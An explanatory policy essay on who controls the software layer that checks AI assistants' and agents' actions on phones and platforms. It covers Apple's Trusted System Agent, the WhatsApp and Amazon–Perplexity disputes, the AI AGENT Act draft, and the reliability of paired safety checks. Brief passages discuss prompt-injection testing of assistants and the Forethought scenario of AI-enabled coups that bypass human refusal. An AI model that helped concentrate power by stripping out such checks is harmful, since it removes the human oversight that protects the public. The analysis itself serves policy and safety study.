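A second AI can still help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an attack misleads the rival assistant 5 percent of the time, and Apple's agent lets through 10 percent of the harmful requests that follow. If the errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent, of attacks succeed. If every attack that misleads the assistant also misleads the agent, 5 percent succeed and the agent adds no protection. Siri AI runs on Google's Gemini models, according to Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026). If the Trusted System Agent also used them, it might offer the least protection to people who chose Gemini as their assistant.

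An outage of the shared agent would also stop every rival assistant on the affected iPhones from acting, whereas users can open another assistant when only one company's fails. Siri AI might keep working if it had its own route to the user's data, but Apple has not explained whether Siri AI would have to go through the agent. Requiring it to do so would give Apple a strong reason to keep the agent working well, though an outage would then stop Siri AI too.

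Capture would be harder to detect with an AI intermediary than with a list of permissions. A refused permission leaves a record, but if an agent gives rivals slightly shorter summaries, takes a second longer or asks the user to confirm more often, users are left with only a vague impression that Siri is better. The agent would also decide whether a request matched the user's "actual expressed" intent, which people can honestly disagree about. And it would receive requests showing what people use competing assistants for. Apple might process them on the phone and never look at them, but rivals would need a way to verify that.

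If Apple's agent held the index of users' messages and habits, they could switch assistants without starting again, because the new assistant would query the same agent. The same arrangement would make it harder to leave the iPhone, unless users could take the index with them. Developers would also depend on Apple to allow new kinds of features. Apple argues that Article 6(7) covers only the kinds of use that a gatekeeper pursues with its own services. On that reading, a rival could insist on the access it needs to match what Siri AI already does, but not on access for a use Apple does not pursue itself.

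### The economic case for access and the case for testing

The Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton and several colleagues set out the general argument for equal access in *Equitable Interoperability* (2021), before the dispute over AI assistants. A platform becomes more valuable as more people and developers use it, so a newcomer with a better product may fail because it starts with neither. If the platform has to connect with the newcomer, both can draw on the same users and developers, and they have to compete on quality. But a dominant company can give competitors a worse version of the connection, so Scott Morton and her colleagues argued for access on terms as good as those the platform gives its own services.

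This argument applies well to assistants. The maker of a calendar app has little reason to write functions just for a new assistant with a thousand users. If it writes them once, in a form that every assistant can call, the new assistant can move meetings on its first day. The argument also explains why the Commission would not wait 18 months. App makers and users would have settled on Siri AI by then, and equal access would have come too late to help much.

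Apple replies that competitors would benefit for free from features it spent years developing, so gatekeepers would invest less in Europe. The delay of Siri AI shows that the rule can make Europeans wait longer for new products. But Apple earns money from the phones themselves, which become more attractive when more assistants work well on them. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger, and the Android changes will not reach users until the summer of 2027.

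The economic argument concerns the terms of access and does not show that access is safe. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, recommended in November 2025 that the Commission align its DMA enforcement with cybersecurity standards and involve ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Apple cites this recommendation to support its position. But an outside standard would bind the platform owner too, because it could be used to show either that a restriction was needed or that it was unnecessary.

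Google's certification could work this way if it replaced phrases such as "adequately hardened" with published tests. An independent laboratory might send the same malicious emails and web pages to Gemini and to each rival, record how often each one took a harmful action, and apply one pass mark to all. The laboratory would have to keep some of the attacks secret and change them often, or developers would train their assistants to pass. Even then, a pass would show only that an assistant resisted the attacks the laboratory had thought of.

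Equal treatment needs a separate test. With an intermediary like Apple's, the tester could submit identical requests, half of them labelled as coming from Siri AI and half as coming from a rival. Suppose the agent completed 92 percent of Siri's requests and 88 percent of the rival's. With 1,000 requests on each side, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

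The gap of 0.04 is about three times the standard error, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. With only 100 requests on each side, the standard error would be about 0.042, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. A small developer could hardly run such a test alone, and neither Google nor Apple has promised outsiders the access they would need. The consultation on Google's draft terms in February 2027 will be an early chance to ask for that access.

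## Proposals for dividing control of the mediation layer, 2025 to 2026

Under the Android decision, Google will write the conditions for rival assistants and approve the people who certify them. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give some of this control to a regulator, users or other companies. Disputes over WhatsApp and Amazon's store show why people want such changes. In both, the platform's owner shut out other companies' AI, and someone outside the company had to decide whether that was allowed.

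### Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Businesses connect their own systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. The EU's competition chief, Ribera (2026), said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that until January 2026 people could also use it to chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, ended this with terms it introduced in October 2025. They excluded companies whose main product on WhatsApp was an AI assistant, though a shop could still use AI to answer its customers. The terms, as quoted by the Italian Competition Authority, let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" which companies to exclude. Meta kept its own assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp.

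The Italian Competition Authority acted first, ordering Meta on 24 December 2025 to suspend WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots during an investigation (*A576*, 2025). Meta said that chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

In March 2026 Meta let the assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The European Commission, which had opened its own case, thought the fee amounted in practice to another ban. It gave Meta five working days from 9 June to restore the old terms, including free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Italy closed its case that month because the Commission had taken it over (MLex, *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case*, 2026).

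Meta objects that OpenAI and other large companies now get free use of a product that European businesses pay for. The objection to a price of zero is fair, and a fee that covered the cost of the extra messages would be easy to defend. But Ribera called Meta's fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", though she gave no details, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). The Commission also rejects the argument about technical strain in the full text of its order, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

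Meta appealed the order to the EU's General Court in August 2026. Unless the court suspends it, the order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* reports that a court suspended an earlier interim order, against the health data company IMS Health, in 2001.

The Commission took nearly eight months from the first ban to the order, which is fast for a competition case. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures* puts the average EU investigation at almost four years, by which time most users would have settled on an assistant. However, the Commission has used its power to order interim measures only twice since the current rules took effect in 2004, so a small developer cannot count on it.

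### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place an order. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California, accusing it of breaking computer fraud laws by entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and by making the agent look like an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer has the same rights as the customer, and that Amazon mainly wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements.

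In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's shop. She thought Amazon would probably show that the customer's permission was not enough. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused her order later that month. Its 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* favours Amazon, because the court held that a company could not rely on users' permission alone after Facebook had told it to stay out.

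Amazon's complaint about disguised agents is sound, because a shop cannot investigate or slow down an agent it cannot recognise. But if the law always requires Amazon's permission, Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, can also refuse agents that identify themselves properly.

### The AI AGENT Act draft

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), proposed by a US senator, would replace most of the platform's discretion with a public register. It would let people appoint a "custodial user agent" on any online platform with more than 50 million US customers. This is software that a user has expressly authorised to act for her, within documented limits and with a right to withdraw. The agent could handle her purchases, posts and account settings on the same terms as she could, but with no greater access than she has.

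The agent's provider would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and the agent would have duties that no contract could waive. Among other things, it would have to:

- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations
- avoid benefiting itself at her expense
- keep her data out of advertising and profiling
- keep a record of its actions and show it to her on request
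- pass its authority to another agent only with her specific permission

A platform could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, one that repeatedly helped with fraud, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also set security standards "to the extent reasonably necessary", but would have to file them with the FTC, which would publish them. A platform that rejected an agent under these standards would have to report its reasons and let the provider try to fix the problem within a set period, provisionally 14 days. Platforms could charge for heavy use, in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access.

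Under this bill, Amazon could not refuse Comet merely because software had placed the order. Perplexity would have to register and let Amazon verify whom the agent was acting for. The bill would help less with WhatsApp, because it covers agents that manage a user's account, not chatbots that people talk to inside another company's app. It also does not clearly cover a phone's operating system. Its definition of a provider lists communications, retail and information services, so Apple could argue that the bill does not cover an agent's access to an iPhone's calendar.

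The strongest part of Warner's bill is its remedy for lock-in. A platform that connects its own agent to its services would have to offer rivals an equivalent connection, and could not change that connection to undermine them. A user who switches agents could still lose what her old agent had learned about her, because the bill entitles her to a record of its actions but does not mention its memory.

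The bill would offer mixed protection against capture. Published standards and refusals would make a pretext easier to spot. The FTC could also recognise independent certifiers, provided that no single platform or agent company owned them or supplied most of their income, which is a stricter rule than the one for Android. But the FTC could overturn a refusal only if it was arbitrary or the platform's own information did not support it, and the bill sets no deadline for appeals, so a competitor could be shut out for months. The register would also give the government a new point of control. If the FTC struck off a provider, every large platform could refuse its agents, so an administration that wanted to remove an agent would need to pressure only one agency. The bill limits the grounds for striking off a provider to breaches of the agent's duties, but one of those duties, avoiding "any reasonably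 foreseeable harm to the user", is broad.

The bill does not deal with outages. It is also only a discussion draft, written for a Congress that ends in January 2027, so a member would have to introduce it in the next Congress.

### Access in tiers

Năsulea and Năsulea (2026), in *The DMA Compliance Trap*, proposed a different division three months before the Android decision. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, published their briefing. It would match the conditions for access to the harm that access could do:

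| Tier | What a rival gets | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary app functions | Normal developer registration |
| 2 | Microphone, screen, voice triggers, sensors and AI hardware | Independent audit under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act |
| 3 | Data on people's searches and clicks | Privacy assessment, limits on use and auditable deletion |

European banking already works somewhat like this. Companies that want access to customers' accounts have to meet stricter requirements for more sensitive data.

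It is possible to satisfy both the DMA and the Cyber Resilience Act, although Năsulea and Năsulea argue that the first demands openness, the second demands the minimum necessary access, and the two are irreconcilable. If Gemini needs the microphone to answer a spoken question, so does a rival, and the DMA allows safeguards that are strictly necessary to protect the system. The tiers are an example of how to satisfy both laws.

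The scheme has two advantages over the certification that the Commission later allowed. It requires an audit before an assistant can watch the screen or listen through the microphone, whereas the July decision lets uncertified assistants do both. Its standard would also come from a public law, so Google would have less room to invent reasons for delay. But the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply only from December 2027, four months after Google has to provide most of the features. The Act also doesn't set a test for whether an assistant resists prompt injection, so an auditor would have to borrow or write one.

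An audit also costs a small developer proportionately more than a large one, so the second tier might protect OpenAI from newcomers as well as protect users. Năsulea and Năsulea want users to be able to grant and withdraw system access. That would help someone leave a bad assistant, although people tend to approve more than they meant to. They also want a clause that would reopen the conditions for review after a large jump in what AI can do. The clause makes sense for agents, but a platform owner could ask for a review whenever a competitor caught up.

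### Agents that work only for the user

The legal proposals mostly concern who may pass the check. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) focus more on who controls the agent. They expect the first successful agents to be "platform agents", which serve the large companies that run them. Such an agent could learn as much about its user as a close friend knows, steer her towards its owner's products and enforce its owner's rules on everything she does online. They also expect it to be harder to leave than a website.

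Their alternative is the "agent advocate", which represents the user much as a lawyer represents a client. It would run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could read several social media feeds for her without exposing her to their tracking, or set up one group chat for friends who use different messaging services. This would weaken lock-in, because she could try a new service without first persuading everyone she knows to move.

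Kapoor and his co-authors do not expect the market to produce advocates on its own. They want governments to fund open models and affordable computing power, since companies like Meta and Google are unlikely to license their models to agents that take revenue from them. They would also stop platforms from blocking agents that use the same interfaces as people. Each agent would have credentials showing what it can do and who is accountable for it. Transactions between agents would go through clearinghouses that monitor for fraud, collusion and prompt injection.

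Kapoor and his co-authors also answer several objections. One is that agents might prove too unreliable for wide use, which is less plausible now than when they wrote. Another is that people might prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, as most already prefer its chatbot. They reply that even some of the risks they describe would justify moving as far towards advocates as safety allows. They concede that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that a company could start with a loyal agent and later change its mind, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They rely mainly on open models to protect users if a company changes its mind, because a user could keep running the old version.

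An advocate on a phone still has to pass the phone's mediation layer, so the platform owner can block even a loyal agent by leaving it off its list of permitted agents. The clearinghouses could also become mediation layers themselves. Kapoor and his co-authors doubt that they would turn into new platforms, because each would perform a single function. Card networks also perform a single function, yet in 2024 the US Justice Department sued Visa, accusing it of monopolising debit payments. If every transaction needed the same clearinghouse, an outage there would also stop every agent.

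### What a second check would add

Splitting the check between two owners is a more direct answer to failure. Suppose that each of two checks wrongly allows 1 percent of bad actions and is down 0.1 percent of the time, and that their mistakes and outages are independent. If approval from either check is enough, a bad action gets through unless both stop it, and the system stops only when both are down:

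- wrong approvals: 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%
- outages: 0.001² = one in a million

If both checks must approve, the results are reversed:

- wrong approvals: 0.01² = 0.01%
- outages: 1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.2%

A third arrangement uses the second check only when the first is down.

| Arrangement | Bad actions allowed | Time down in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1% | 8.8 hours |
| Either may approve | 1.99% | 32 seconds |
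| Both must approve | 0.01% | 17.5 hours |
| Second check on standby | About 1% | 32 seconds |

Standby lets an attacker who can crash the first check choose which of the two to face, although it looks like the best compromise. A designer could instead vary the rule by action. Approval from either check might be enough to look up a free hour in a calendar, while a large payment would need both. Requiring both also blocks more legitimate work. If each check independently refuses 3 percent of harmless actions, together they refuse 1 − 0.97², or 5.9 percent.

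These figures depend heavily on the two checks failing independently. Suppose the checks share a piece of software that causes a tenth of each one's mistakes. Then 0.1 percent of bad actions get past both because of the shared software, and coincidental failures bring the total to about 0.108 percent, nearly 11 times the 0.01 percent for independent checks. An attacker who tried 1,000 different attacks would have about a 66 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 10 percent if the checks were independent.

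Outages are even more sensitive to shared software. If that software also causes a tenth of each check's downtime, the arrangement in which either check may approve an action is down for about 53 minutes a year instead of 32 seconds. Two companies could easily end up sharing software this way by building their checks on the same language model.

Adding a second owner makes some forms of capture harder and others easier, depending on the approval rule. If both owners must approve an action, neither can secretly let its own agent break the rules, but either can block a competitor. If one approval is enough, neither can exclude a competitor alone, but the system is only as secure as the more careless owner's check. A second owner reduces lock-in only if users can replace one of the checks.

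### Owner override and competing rulebooks

An override for AI agents could be narrower than the one Schoen proposed for trusted computing. For example, a user could allow an assistant that is not on her phone's approved list while keeping the rule that no agent may send bank documents to a new address. The override would need a control that agents cannot reach, such as a physical button, because an agent that taps and types on the screen could otherwise approve its own override. The override could also include a one-day delay, like Android's for unregistered apps.

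An override would limit capture and lock-in on the phone itself. It would do less elsewhere, because a bank that used attestation could reject any phone with an override in force. During an outage, the override would help only if it worked without the mediation layer, but attackers would then have the same reason to cause outages as they do with a fail-open system.

Few users will want to write their own rules, so another proposal would let them choose a rulebook. The platform owner would run one enforcement mechanism, and consumer groups, security companies or employers would supply the rules, much as Linux lets different groups supply security modules. Ad blockers have worked this way for years. One browser extension can apply lists from many volunteers, and users can switch off any list they dislike.

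The history of ad blockers also shows two ways this arrangement can go wrong. First, a rule supplier can have interests of its own. The company behind Adblock Plus takes payment from large advertisers whose ads its default list allows. Second, whoever owns the enforcement mechanism still decides what the rules can inspect and block. Google, which makes the Chrome browser, replaced the interface that the most powerful blockers used with one that limits their rules. Google cited security, privacy and speed, but it also earns most of its money from advertising.

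A faulty rulebook would affect only the people who had chosen it, which is better than a faulty update that affects everyone, but a fault in the shared mechanism would still affect all users. Rulebooks can also conflict. The safest way to combine them is to refuse an action if any rulebook forbids it, but then one overcautious supplier can stop the whole agent. Switching phones would become easier only if the next phone could read the same rulebook.

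### Neutral control of MCP

In December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation sits under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were among its supporters. Its board handles money and membership, while the protocol's maintainers keep control of technical decisions.

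Neutral governance of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reduces the risk that Anthropic, or a company that bought it, could change the standard to favour its own agents. A common standard also makes it easier to leave a platform, because a developer can offer the same tools to agents from many companies. However, MCP specifies how an agent calls a tool, not whether the call is allowed, and Microsoft still chooses the default conditions for servers in the Windows registry. To have much effect on capture, a neutral body would have to govern the list of admitted agents, or at least hear appeals about it. A flaw in MCP, or in a widely used library for it, could also expose products from all the companies that use it.

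### Two signatures and a public log

Saltzer and Schroeder suggested in 1975 that a system might wait for a second person before changing its permissions. A modern version could make each phone or PC refuse a new set of rules unless it passed these tests:

1. Two organisations have signed it, each with its own key.
2. A public log contains it.
3. It has already run on a small share of machines without serious trouble.

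The log would need protection against an operator who shows different rules to different people. Web browsers rely on logs with this protection to catch fraudulent website certificates. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. Changing any entry changes that value, so outsiders can compare the values they received to check that they were shown the same log. A phone can confirm that its rules are in the log without downloading all of it. In a log of about a million entries, it needs only 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Apple uses a similar method for Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests that an iPhone cannot handle alone. The phone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple could apply the same method to the rules of its proposed Trusted System Agent.

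Requiring two signatures would have made an attack like the one on LiteLLM harder, because the stolen publishing passwords would not have been enough. It might not have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty file, since a second signer who used the same validation program would have approved it too. Urgent changes need a faster route. One signature could be enough for a rule that expires after a day, though even a day is long enough to shut out a competitor during a product launch. Publishing rules immediately could help attackers avoid them, so the log might show only each rule's hash at first and the full text a week later.

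A log is most useful when the rules are readable. If a language model makes the decisions, the log can prove that somebody replaced the model, but only comparative tests can show whether the new one treats a rival's requests more harshly.

These controls matter most against people at the top of an organisation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a few people seize power because they would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials who might refuse. A mediation layer over a government's AI agents could partly replace this human check by blocking unlawful orders. But a leader who controlled the layer's rules could remove that check from every agent with one change. Requiring two signatures from the same company or ministry gives little protection, because one superior can order both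 people to sign.

The Forethought report recommends security that holds even against senior executives, independent audits for hidden loyalties in AI models, and military AI from several providers. It is based on scenarios and past coups, which cannot establish how likely an AI-enabled coup is. For a mediation layer, its advice implies that the second key should belong to an organisation that the holder of the first cannot command or dismiss, such as a court-appointed body or an opposition-led committee. Buying from several providers would help only if no single official could rewrite the rules for all of them.
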